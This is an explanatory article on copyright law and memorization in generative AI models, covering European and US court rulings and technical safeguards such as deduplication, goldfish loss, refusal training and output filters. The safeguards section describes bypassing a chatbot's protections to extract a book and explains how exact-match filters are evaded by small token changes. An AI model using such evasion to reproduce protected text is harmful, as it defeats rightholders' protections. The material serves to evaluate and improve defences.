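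Judge Smith would first have had to decide what it means for weights to store a work, though, and the two courts may well disagree on that. British law defines copying to include storing a work in any medium by electronic means. The Munich judges inferred a copy from people's ability to extract the work, and considered the mechanism irrelevant. Judge Smith paid more attention to what the weights are and how training produces them. A British judge who followed her closely might accept that a model reproduces a photograph and still question whether its weights ever stored it. Concluding that they didn't would be awkward to defend, because the model must hold enough information to produce the photograph, but her judgment doesn't rule it out.

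The type of model probably matters less. Stable Diffusion generates a picture by gradually removing noise rather than choosing one token after another, but researchers have extracted memorized images from it, including the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz described earlier. The Munich chamber applied the same test to ChatGPT and to Suno's system, which contains a diffusion component.

### A dolphin article and a chatbot that searches the web

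On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion in *Like Company v Google*, the first case about generative AI to reach the CJEU. An advocate general is an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the judges.

Like Company runs Hungarian websites, one of which covers Lake Balaton. In July 2023 it published an article about a singer called Kozsó, who hoped to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. Someone later asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a summary. As Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, recounts, Gemini's answer described a special pool measuring 25 by 15 metres, with a depth of 5 metres and a volume of 1,000 cubic metres, and mentioned critics who feared for the dolphins and the environment. None of this was in the article. (A pool of that size would hold up to 1,875 cubic metres, so the invented figures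 don't fit together very well either.)

Like Company relies on a separate right that EU law gives press publishers over online uses of their publications, not on copyright in the article. Its complaint mainly concerns text that Gemini retrieved from the web, so the case is much less informative about memorized text than the Munich rulings.

The Hungarian court also asked whether training a language model reproduces press articles and whether the mining exception permits it. Szpunar advises the CJEU not to answer, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because he doesn't regard training as an "online use" of a press publication. He discusses the questions anyway, but warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*).

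He thinks that training a language model on protected works involves reproducing them, and he includes "the trained model in itself" in that analysis. He concludes that the mining exception generally permits such training. This is more favourable to developers than the Suno judgment, which suggested that the exception might be unavailable until they can prevent memorization. But the CJEU can decide the Hungarian case without considering trained models, and a provisional view on a question without any supporting facts won't settle OpenAI's appeal in Munich.

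### When a chatbot's answer reproduces an article

Szpunar starts from the principle that publishers have no monopoly on news. A chatbot may repeat the facts in an article, but its provider can infringe the publisher's right in two situations. The first is when the chatbot accesses the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall. The second, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), is when the chatbot's answer recognizably reuses the article's form of expression to such an extent that the user no longer needs to read the original.

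A paraphrase can still infringe under this test. An answer that retells a reporter's account in the same order, with the same emphasis and lightly changed wording, might replace the article without containing a long verbatim match. A 29-word match, one of the longest that OpenAI reported from its search of ChatGPT conversations, would rarely replace a whole article. For the reporter's copyright, however, copying eleven sufficiently original words can be enough to infringe under *Infopaq*, even if people still need to read the rest of the article.

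Szpunar doesn't think the answer about the dolphins meets the test, because so much of it had no basis in the article. That seems sensible for this right, because a reader who relied on Gemini would have read a lot about a pool that didn't exist and would still have needed the article to find out what Kozsó had proposed.

Frequency matters when a publisher claims that the provider has made its articles available to the public. Szpunar would generally find an infringement of that right when an article's form of expression is systematically recognizable in the chatbot's answers to questions about it. The relevant rate is the share of answers about the article that reproduce its expression. Conversations about recipes and homework lowered the rate in OpenAI's figures, but they would not affect this one. If 200 people ask about an article and 150 of them receive most of its expression, that looks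 systematic, even if Gemini has answered a billion other questions.

### When the provider is responsible

Under Szpunar's test, a chatbot's provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if the provider hasn't taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively. He also rejects Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free have implicitly licensed chatbots to reuse them.

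The Munich court looked mainly at who determined the output. It held OpenAI and Suno directly liable because their models had supplied protected material in response to open-ended prompts, and neither judgment exempts developers with good safeguards. Szpunar's approach gives safeguards more weight and is closer to the duty of care proposed in *Copyright in Formaldehyde*. Under that approach, a provider that blocked nearly all infringing answers could argue that it wasn't responsible for the few that got through.

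If the higher court in Munich applied this approach to song lyrics, OpenAI would have a new argument, but it would probably fail. OpenAI's safeguards can hardly have worked for those nine songs if a simple question was enough to obtain the lyrics. Suno could point out that GEMA needed 176 attempts for "Atemlos", but it would then have to show that the low rate resulted from its own measures and not just from the randomness of its generator.

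An advocate general's opinion doesn't bind the CJEU, and the judges have only begun to deliberate. Szpunar's proposals concern the press publishers' right and text retrieved from the web. So even if the judges adopt them, national courts would still have to decide whether the same rules of responsibility apply to copyright works that a model has memorized.

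## United States rulings and pending cases

American judges have ruled on the copies that developers make to train models, and on whether a chatbot's answers can infringe. None has yet decided whether a model's weights reproduce the works it has memorized, a question the Munich court has ruled on. Part of the reason is that most of the more than one hundred pending generative AI lawsuits counted by Lemley and Cooper are about training. In those cases, the developer concedes that its training data contains copies and defends them as fair use, so a judge can decide the case without examining what remains of the works in the finished model.

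### Two claims that went too far

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, one of the earliest cases, the novelist Paul Tremblay and other authors argued that every output of a model trained on their books was an infringing derivative work, or adaptation. On that theory, an output would infringe even if it didn't resemble the books at all. A California judge dismissed the claim in February 2024 because the plaintiffs hadn't identified any output that was substantially similar to their books.

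The dismissal meant only that a plaintiff has to produce an output that resembles a book, and it gave OpenAI no protection for such outputs. The plaintiffs' claim over training also survived, and their suit has since become part of the New York litigation against OpenAI.

Other plaintiffs argued that the model itself is a derivative work of everything in its training data. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed this claim in *Kadrey v. Meta* in November 2023, calling it "nonsensical" because nobody could see Meta's models as an adaptation of any of the plaintiffs' books. Researchers later failed, in thousands of attempts, to extract lead plaintiff Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* from Llama 3.1 70B. Under the plaintiffs' theory, the model would still have infringed Kadrey's copyright just as much as J. K. Rowling's.

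### What *Andersen* left open

Sarah Andersen and two other artists made a similar claim against Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Judge William Orrick dismissed it in October 2023 but let them amend their complaint, which had said the model contained "compressed copies" of its training images. He told them to explain whether they meant stored pictures or mathematical instructions for reconstructing them, and to support their answer with facts.

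The artists then cited researchers who had extracted training images from Stable Diffusion. They also quoted Stability's then chief executive, who had said the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. In August 2024 Orrick let the claims over the model proceed. He wrote that the images might be in the model as mathematical representations, and so fixed in a different medium from the originals, but that this did not bar the claim at that stage.

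When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Orrick therefore didn't decide whether Stable Diffusion contains anyone's pictures. He left that for the artists to prove, and he recognized that their claims over the model and over its distribution both depend on it.

The executive's claim is weak evidence for the plaintiffs because it implies a compression ratio of 50,000 to 1, close to the 64,000 to 1 that helped Stability win in London. The plaintiffs need evidence that the model memorized particular works of theirs, and researchers who tried to extract images from Stable Diffusion succeeded with only a small fraction of them.

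Of the cases discussed here, *Andersen* deals most directly with the status of the weights. It concerns pictures, but the same definition of a copy applies to text, so other judges would look at the result.

### Memorized books that no user saw

The plaintiffs in *Bartz v. Anthropic* argued that the models behind Claude had memorized their books. In his June 2025 ruling on fair use, Judge William Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that each finished model retained compressed copies of the works and could have reproduced them almost verbatim if prompted.

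Alsup still held that training was fair use. The plaintiffs hadn't alleged that any infringing output had reached a user, and Anthropic ran software between the model and its users to stop such outputs. He added that the case would have been different if users had seen infringing text, and that the plaintiffs could bring such a case if that ever happened.

*Bartz* is the nearest American counterpart to the Munich rulings because the judge assumed that the model contained many memorized books. He made no finding on this, so the case doesn't establish that weights are copies under the statute. It does give some support to Lemley and Cooper's view that fair use can excuse a copy that stays inside the model and only influences new text.

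How much support Judge Alsup's ruling offers depends on how well the filter has to work. Researchers later recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only by bypassing its safeguards. A judge could treat that as a failure of the safeguards or as a deliberate effort to defeat them, and Alsup had no reason to decide between those views.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup also ruled that fair use didn't excuse the library of pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle that part of the case. The settlement doesn't release claims over outputs, so an author who finds that Claude reproduces a chapter of their book can still sue.

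### Fifty words in *Kadrey*

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Chhabria decided in *Kadrey* that Meta's training was also fair use. In tests, prompts designed to make Llama repeat its training data never produced more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book. Chhabria thought this was too little to matter.

A 50-word extract is 0.05% of a 100,000-word novel, and nobody would read it in place of the book. But the judge's finding concerned thirteen authors, and Llama models barely reproduce most of their books. If J.K. Rowling had been a plaintiff, the same tests on Llama 3.1 70B would have produced a very different record.

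Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by the plaintiff Ta-Nehisi Coates, but most of it too weakly for anyone to extract. Chhabria's approach doesn't count such weak memorization. This seems reasonable for fair use, since text that nobody can obtain doesn't compete with the book.

Chhabria wrote that his ruling bound only those thirteen authors and didn't mean that Meta's conduct was lawful in general. He thought that authors might often win by showing market dilution, in which large numbers of machine-written books reduce sales of human-written ones, but the plaintiffs had hardly tried to prove it. This theory doesn't depend on regurgitation, so if other judges accept it, a developer could lose even after eliminating every verbatim output.

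Neither Bartz v. Anthropic nor Kadrey v. Meta decided whether it is infringement for a model to reproduce a protected book for the public, although the two rulings are sometimes cited together as if they had settled the question. In Bartz, Judge Alsup assumed extensive memorization but had no infringing outputs before him. In Kadrey, Judge Chhabria had outputs that were too short to matter.

### Articles and dragons in New York

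Judge Sidney Stein has considered outputs twice, both times on motions to dismiss. In April 2025 he allowed the newspapers' claims over ChatGPT's outputs to proceed. The *New York Times* had attached the 100 near-verbatim examples described earlier.

Because the outputs were so close to the articles, similarity was easier to establish than OpenAI's responsibility for the copying. The newspapers argued that users infringe when they obtain the articles and that OpenAI contributes to that infringement. Judge Stein held that the newspapers had plausibly alleged that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, what users were doing. The US Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony*, about an internet provider's liability for its customers' copying, bears directly on such claims.

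In October 2025 Stein turned to the authors' claims. This time the outputs shared no long passages with the originals. They included the summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* mentioned earlier, which was a few hundred words long, and an outline for an alternative sequel to the second book in the series. Stein applied New York's "more discerning" observer test. He held that such an observer could easily find the summary and the novel substantially similar, because the summary repeated the novel's plot, characters and themes and conveyed its overall tone and feel. He left the question of fair use for later.

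The result is open to criticism because encyclopedias and study guides routinely publish summaries like this one. If every detailed summary of a novel is presumptively infringing, their publishers also depend on fair use. But Stein decided only that a jury could find similarity, and a jury might well decide otherwise.

The October ruling matters here because it concerns a kind of copying that extraction probability can't measure. If 1,000 people ask ChatGPT to summarize *A Game of Thrones*, each will probably receive a differently worded summary, so the probability of any particular wording is close to zero. Yet nearly all the summaries will contain Martin's characters and plot. A test for 50-token matches can therefore find nothing even when the model is almost certain to produce a summary of this kind.

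Such a summary also does not prove that the weights contain the novel, because a model could learn the plot from reviews and fan sites without memorizing a page of Martin's prose. The ruling may therefore widen developers' liability for outputs, but it does little to support rightholders' claims that the model itself is a copy.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for the first time on whether training an AI system is fair use. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion.

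Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos for training its system to recognize which passages answer a legal question. Each memo contained a question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, graded by how well they answered it. The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes. For 2,243 headnotes, the trial judge found the question so close to the headnote, and so unlike the underlying opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

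In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, the Third Circuit held that Thomson Reuters's headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She noted that Ross's system was not generative. It answered questions with excerpts from about ten million public-domain judicial opinions and created no new text.

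Ross argued that its users never saw a headnote. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the court looked beyond the training step to the product, which helped lawyers find relevant law, as the headnotes do. It concluded that the use was "minimally transformative, at best". Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions but used the headnotes because that was easier. Ross was also building a substitute for Westlaw, so the market factor also weighed against it.

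On the amount taken, Ross argued that it had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. (That would be about 22,000, but the ruling covers 2,243, or about 0.008%.) The court replied that each headnote is a complete work. Owners of lyrics, poems and news articles could make the same argument, because a developer can't defend copying a whole song by pointing out that it copied many others.

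### How far *Ross* reaches

Ross's case differs greatly from one about a chatbot. Before the appeal was heard, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) listed three differences: Ross's system wasn't generative, headnotes are less creative than most works in the other lawsuits, and Ross competed more directly with the company it copied from. Lawyers still expect pending cases to test the reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

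The Ross case matters for regurgitation mainly because it involved so little of it. Ross's questions to the court, listed in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, describe a search engine "that produced only non-infringing outputs", but Ross still lost. A developer that prevents every verbatim output therefore removes one argument against fair use, but can still lose because of its product's purpose.

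That reasoning puts some chatbots at more legal risk than others. A service that answers questions about the day's news has much the same purpose as a newspaper. It's harder to say that a general-purpose chatbot has the same purpose as a novel, since most people don't use ChatGPT to read stories by Ta-Nehisi Coates. In any case, judges in New York and California don't have to follow the Third Circuit.

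The appeal in *Ross* can't settle the legal status of model weights or outputs. The trial judge sent the Third Circuit only two questions, whether the headnotes and Westlaw's index were original and whether Ross's use was fair, and the copying at issue was in the memos. Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

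### The motions in *In re OpenAI*

The largest pending case is the New York litigation, which combines the newspapers' suits against OpenAI and Microsoft with a proposed class action by book authors. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the important facts are undisputed. According to Sag's *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, the decision will be the first on training in the federal circuit that includes New York and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims.

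Training is the main issue, but the motions cover more than that. In their brief of 23 October, as PayAuthors summarizes it, the publishers also argue that:

- retrieving their articles to answer questions isn't fair use
- they never gave OpenAI an implied licence, since they objected through their terms of use, by blocking its crawlers and by suing
- OpenAI designed its text-extraction tools to strip out copyright notices and similar information
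- damages should run per article

Statutory damages could differ by billions of dollars depending on whether each newspaper article counts as a separate work. A successful plaintiff who qualifies for statutory damages normally receives at least $750 per work, which would come to $8.1 billion for 10.8 million articles. But the statute counts all the parts of a compilation as one work, so the total would be far smaller if a whole edition of a newspaper counts once.

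The publishers have held back their claims over ChatGPT's outputs until Stein rules on whether OpenAI destroyed evidence, so his decision on the motions may not resolve those claims. Outputs will still matter to that decision because both sides use them as evidence about fair use. OpenAI relies on the 24 matches its expert found in the sample of 20 million conversations, and the publishers rely on extraction experiments.

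The case could decide whether the weights are a copy. The *Times*'s original complaint alleges that the GPT models have memorized its articles and that OpenAI and Microsoft infringe by storing and reproducing those models. But Stein could rule on training without reaching that issue.

### The arguments over fair use

OpenAI and Microsoft say that their models learn from works instead of reproducing them. Sag largely agrees. He considers memorization "mostly irrelevant" to fair use because he would judge models by their outputs in realistic use.

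He concedes that even a tiny rate of memorization can amount to a lot of text, such as 0.001% of trillions of tokens. For a training set of ten trillion tokens, that would be 100 million tokens, or roughly 750 novels of 100,000 words each. Memorization is concentrated in popular works, so an average rate that sounds negligible can include several complete books. If the same amount of text were spread evenly over the training set as stray sentences, few authors would have much reason to complain.

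The publishers say that OpenAI's own experts admit the models didn't need news articles to learn general patterns. This argument has become stronger since the motions were filed, because in *Ross* the Third Circuit also asked whether the copying was necessary or merely convenient. OpenAI can fairly respond that a model can probably do without the work of any one publisher or novelist, but if each of them can object on that ground, the developer will have nothing to train on.

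They disagree just as much about licensing. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightholders, argues that a market for AI training licences already exists, citing agreements such as the one between the *Times* and Amazon. Unlicensed training would then cost publishers income. Sag replies that these deals sell access to valuable collections, and that nobody could clear the rights to the whole internet, because finding and paying hundreds of millions of owners would cost more than most of the permissions are worth. Both could be right, since AI developers can clearly license the *Times* but not every forum post. The answer may depend on whether Stein considers the market for these publishers' works or for training data as a whole.

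Sag would count it against OpenAI, even without verbatim copying, if the company extracted information from a particular source to build a direct substitute for it, because this may destroy the incentive to produce the source. A chatbot that retells one newspaper's investigation each morning might be such a substitute, but the court would need evidence that readers had switched to it.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, told the court that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't, Rijo reports. If Stein adopts that position, OpenAI would win on training but still face liability for some of what ChatGPT displays.

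### Fifty-six briefs and the government's view

Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. Publishers, record companies and writers' and actors' unions support the plaintiffs, while technology companies, library associations and digital-rights groups support OpenAI and Microsoft. A week earlier, OpenAI had published favourable excerpts from 20 filings, including Sag's, without mentioning any that supported the newspapers. The briefs give Stein more arguments to consider than the parties could fit into their own, though the number on each side has no legal weight.

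On 1 September, the Justice Department separately filed a 20-page statement of interest, which lets the government express a view in a case it isn't part of. The department urged Stein to hold that training on copyrighted works is fair use. It argued that requiring paid licences would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage, according to Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*. That argument is about industrial policy and fits awkwardly into the four fair use factors, which concern the use and the work, not foreign competition.

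The Justice Department's legal argument is more helpful on regurgitation because, as Sag explains in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, it distinguishes the training process from any infringing outputs that a model later produces. Rightholders could accept that distinction and still sue over an article that ChatGPT repeats. But the distinction doesn't settle how to treat the model's weights. An article memorized in them is both a result of training and the source of an output, so a court could group it with either.

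Stein doesn't have to follow the government's position, and the government may itself be divided. Fischer and Flynn (2026) report in *Scoop* that the filing surprised key agencies. The US Copyright Office had been considerably less favorable to developers, having reasoned in 2025 that weights are fixed copies of whatever they contain.

### Song lyrics and Claude

*Concord v. Anthropic* is the American lawsuit most similar to the Munich case against OpenAI. Music publishers sued in October 2023 over the lyrics of at least 500 songs. According to their complaint, Claude gave a nearly identical copy of the lyrics to Katy Perry's "Roar" when asked for them, and returned much of Don McLean's "American Pie" when asked for a new song about the death of Buddy Holly.

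The second example is more troubling than anything in the Munich evidence, because the prompt didn't name the song or ask for an existing one. A user could easily have mistaken the result for original work and published it.

Judge Eumi Lee has so far ruled only on preliminary matters. In March 2025 she refused to bar Anthropic from training on the lyrics while the case continued, because the publishers hadn't shown that this would cause them irreparable harm. Anthropic had already agreed to maintain safeguards against reproducing the lyrics. The next day she dismissed the claims that Anthropic is liable for its users' infringement, because the publishers hadn't adequately alleged that actual users had infringed. The publishers amended their complaint, and in October 2025 she let those claims proceed.

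These rulings show a practical difference from Germany. In Munich, GEMA's own test prompts were enough because the court held OpenAI directly responsible for the outputs. An American plaintiff who relies on indirect liability must show that someone else infringed, and a publisher that prompts a chatbot for its own lyrics can hardly count as that infringer. Such a claim may therefore require records of ordinary use, even if extraction tests have already shown that the model memorized the song.

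The publishers also argued that Anthropic would have had no reason to build filters to block lyrics if nobody was asking Claude for them. At this stage, that argument helped them allege that Anthropic knew what its users were doing. Deciding the case on that basis would be perverse, because it would give developers a reason not to look for infringement.

In this case, the court can decide when lyrics in an output infringe, who is liable, and whether training on the lyrics was fair use. A jury would have little trouble finding similarity if the output contains a whole song. The publishers have since filed a second suit, for $3 billion, and Anthropic has asked the court to dismiss part of it.

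### What each case can decide

The table includes *Bartz*, even though it settled, because other courts still cite it. "Possible" means that the issue is part of the case, but the judge could decide the case without ruling on it.

| Case | Latest position described above | Status of weights | Outputs | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Andersen v. Stability AI* | Claims over the model survived in August 2024 | Yes, for an image generator | Possible | Yes |
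| *In re OpenAI*, newspapers | Summary-judgment motions pending | Possible | Yes, but probably later | Yes |
| *In re OpenAI*, authors (including *Tremblay*) | Summary-judgment motions pending | Possible, but less likely | Yes, including summaries | Yes |
| *Concord v. Anthropic* | Claims over users' outputs survived in October 2025 | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Ross lost on appeal and has asked for a rehearing | No | No | Yes, for a non-generative system |
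| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Meta won on fair use in June 2025 | No | No | Decided for thirteen authors |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Settled in 2025 | Assumed, not decided | Not alleged | Decided by the trial judge |

Even when a case directly raises whether a model's weights are a copy of a protected work, the judge may not decide the question. Courts often assume that the defendant copied and go straight to fair use, as Judge Alsup did, and if the defendant wins on that ground, the court need not decide whether the model was a copy. Courts have less reason to skip the question when a company has published its weights. Training copies never leave the developer's servers, so a claim that the company distributed a work to the public has to rest on what the downloaded file contains. Stability published the weights of Stable Diffusion, and Meta published those of Llama 3.1 70B, but no owner of a novel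 that Llama can recite has yet brought such a claim to judgment.

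## Safeguards: what tests show and what developers must do

Judge Alsup's ruling for Anthropic depended partly on software that kept infringing text from reaching users. The Munich court's order against OpenAI also covers the lyrics inside the model, which such software cannot remove. Developers have tried to address both problems by cleaning the training data, changing how training works, teaching models to refuse, checking answers, and removing works from models after training. Researchers have tested all of these measures, mostly on small open-weight models, and none reliably prevents all copying.

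### Removing duplicates and blocked sources

Models tend to memorize text that appears often in their training data, so a simple precaution is to delete the repeats. One method removes any run of 50 tokens that has already appeared in the collection. Another compares whole documents and drops those that are nearly identical. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models with 1.5 billion weights on a web collection with and without its duplicates. When writing without a prompt, the models trained without duplicates produced about a tenth as much memorized text as those trained with them.

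Deduplication reduced memorization only slightly in the Pythia models, according to *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), possibly because the deduplicated dataset was smaller and training went through it one and a half times. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that some memorization also occurs with little or no duplication.

Near-copies are a larger problem. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in the Pile, the collection used to train Pythia, a tenth of the sequences that appear 32 times also have more than 32 near-copies. *Merlin* (2026) cites the same research for the finding that a near-copy adds about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. At that rate, if a sequence has 32 exact copies and 32 near-copies, deleting all but one of the exact copies would remove only slightly more than half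 of their combined effect on memorization.

Developers can also leave out of their training data any websites whose owners have opted out. The Swiss developers of Apertus, a family of open models, applied opt-outs retroactively to pages collected earlier (*Apertus*, 2025). This excludes a publisher's own site but not copies of its articles elsewhere. Licensing doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that licenses posts from Reddit, some of which may contain infringing text.

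### Training that skips tokens

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make each token in the training text more probable, given the tokens before it. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, propose leaving some tokens out of this calculation. Training minimizes a number called the loss, which they define as

loss = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

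Here xᵢ is the token at position i, Gᵢ is 0 if training skips that token and 1 otherwise, and |G| is the number of tokens not skipped. The model still uses a skipped token as context for later ones, but it isn't trained to predict that token. When the model later generates the passage, it must predict the skipped token without that training, and a wrong prediction usually makes the text that follows diverge from the original. Hans and colleagues call this the goldfish loss.

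Training has to skip the same tokens whenever a passage recurs, or the model will learn the skipped tokens from another copy. The software therefore decides whether to skip each token using a number computed from the 13 tokens before it, so the same 13 tokens always lead to the same decision.

In an earlier example, a model that gave each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.99 reproduced the whole passage in about 60% of runs. If training had skipped 12 of those tokens and the model gave each a probability of 0.3 instead, the whole passage would appear about once in 2.8 million runs.

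Skipping tokens during training works less well for short or predictable passages. Hans and colleagues calculate the effect of skipping a third of the tokens when the model can still guess each skipped token with 95% probability. The chance of reproducing a 256-token passage falls from 77% to about 1%, but for a 16-token passage it falls only from 98% to 75%. Sixteen tokens are about twelve words, and copying that many can be enough to infringe copyright in Europe.

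In a deliberately extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model 100 times on 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorized 84 of them with ordinary training and none with the goldfish loss. The main drawback of the goldfish loss is that it requires more training. If it skips a quarter of the tokens, the model has to read about a third more text to learn from the same number of tokens.

Skipping far fewer tokens can also work. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested a model with 8 billion weights that skipped only 2% of tokens. The paper uses a score called Rouge-L, which measures how much of the original appears in the output in the same order, even with other words in between. After 128 exposures to a text, the ordinary model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the goldfish model stayed below 0.4.

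The method also works on much larger models, but it can't undo earlier memorization. *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes further training on Wikipedia pages for models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights. Skipping half the tokens reduced exact matches to about the level for unseen pages. The larger model still showed a small rise in exact matches, probably because it had memorized the skipped tokens before the experiment.

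The developers of Apertus trained its models with the goldfish loss on 15 trillion tokens, including books from Project Gutenberg that they had inserted as a test. After up to 128 exposures, and with prompts of up to 5,000 tokens, the largest model's average score was about 0.18, no higher than for books it hadn't seen.

The exceptions were 22 of 10,672 test passages, all from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. Many websites reproduce these texts with different line breaks or spacing. A single extra token changes which words training skips, so the model can learn the words skipped in one version from another. A popular novel that circulates in several pirated formats would presumably have the same problem. The goldfish loss may therefore give the least protection to the books that models are most likely to memorize.

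### Training a model to refuse

A developer can train a model to prefer a refusal or another harmless answer over a memorized passage. Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with two others in *CopyShield*. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B 20 times on five public-domain novels, including *Dracula*, to make it memorize them. They then gave it 200 opening passages to continue, 200 questions about plot events, and 200 short factual questions that it should answer.

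The first method, refusal training, shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better one. The second, contrastive decoding, leaves the model's weights unchanged and lowers the probability of any token that a small model trained on the novels strongly predicts. The third uses a classifier that examines the model's internal state before the model answers and substitutes a refusal if the answer seems likely to copy a book.

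| Safeguard | Average share of each passage reproduced | Plot answers flagged by software as too similar | Factual answers that broke down into repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 10 of 200 | 8% |
| Contrastive decoding | 19.2–20.3% | 7–8 of 200 | 0–2% |
| Refusal training | 0.2% | 11 of 200 | 58% |
| Internal classifier | 2.9% | 1 of 200 | 6% |

Refusal training nearly eliminated verbatim copying in one model, but it left the model repeating itself in more than half of its answers to factual questions. After the same training, another model, Mistral 7B, repeated itself in only 10% of its answers, but the share of text it reproduced fell less sharply, from 14.1% to 5.5%.

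The classifier's score on plot questions was low because it blocked 84% of them. It also blocked 16% of the factual questions, such as who Jonathan Harker is, although copyright doesn't prevent anyone from answering them.

The software probably undercounts close paraphrase. It flagged 5% of the unprotected model's plot answers, but when three people read 50 of those answers, at least two of the three saw a possible copyright risk in 48% of them. With refusal training, the share was still 32%. The New York ruling on *A Game of Thrones* showed that a paraphrase can matter legally as much as an exact copy.

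Nobody in this test tried to defeat the safeguards. Someone who tries may obtain much more protected text, as the extraction of *Harry Potter* from Claude and the fine-tuning of GPT-4o showed.

A simpler safeguard is a hidden instruction telling the chatbot not to reproduce copyrighted text. In Wei and colleagues' tests on memorized news articles, a model with this instruction beat a randomly chosen alternative in 54% of comparisons, compared with 20% for a model with no safeguard. The instruction helps, but some answers were still close copies.

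### Why exact-match filters miss near-copies

An output filter compares a model's answer with a list of protected texts before the user sees it. Some filters discard the whole answer if they find a match. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) presents a filter that checks each token before the software adds it to the answer. If the token would complete a forbidden run of words, the model has to choose another.

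A compact index called a Bloom filter makes it practical to check every token against a huge collection. The index never misses a run of tokens that it contains, though it occasionally blocks a harmless one. For the 800-gigabyte Pile, an index of the ten-token runs that occur more than once took up 1.6 gigabytes. Including the runs that occur only once increased this to 40.5 gigabytes.

A filter that blocks every exact match on its list can still let a recognizable copy through. Suppose it forbids any run of ten tokens from a novel. The model reproduces nine, the filter rejects the tenth, and the model outputs a synonym or an extra space instead, which restarts the count. A 50-token passage can get through with only five changed tokens, which is within the tolerance that Cooper and colleagues use for near-verbatim copies.

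A model that has memorized the novel well will often return to the original wording after each change. Ippolito and colleagues saw this happen without anyone asking for it, as models inserted misspellings, altered punctuation or replaced "and" with "&". In their measurements, counting near-copies as well as exact ones as much as doubled the amount of memorized text. They also got memorized code past the filter in GitHub's programming assistant Copilot. (GitHub has since described that filter as catching near matches too.)

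A developer that tests only for exact wording can miss near-verbatim reproduction. Cooper and colleagues found that some passages had zero probability of being reproduced exactly but a probability above 85% of being reproduced near-verbatim.

In Wei and colleagues' experiment with memorized news, the token-by-token filter did barely better than no safeguard, beating a randomly chosen alternative in 25% of comparisons, against 20% without it. The filter was much more effective when the model was copying from an article supplied with the question, where it raised a larger model's figure from 16% to 63%. This gives it an advantage over cleaning the training data for chatbots that search the web, because cleaning doesn't affect the text they retrieve.

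Developers could make their filters less literal, but the filters would then also block more lawful quotations and stock phrases. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) instead runs a powerful model alongside a small one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, so it needs no list of protected text. At each step, the software combines the two models' probabilities, within a fixed limit on how far the result may depart from the small model's. This limit satisfies a formal standard called near access-freeness. The two models tend to disagree sharply when the powerful one is reciting something, so the software then relies more on the small one.

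In tests on 16 copyrighted novels, this method closed at most 75% of the gap in copying between the powerful model and the small one. With Llama 3.1 70B, it needed only about 10% more computation. That is a better trade-off than most of the other methods offer.

### Removing a work after training

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen a particular text. The developer trains the model to assign that text a lower probability or to give a different answer, and usually also trains it on other material to preserve its general abilities. Unlearning is the obvious remedy when a rightholder complains about a finished model, because retraining a large model from scratch is extremely expensive.

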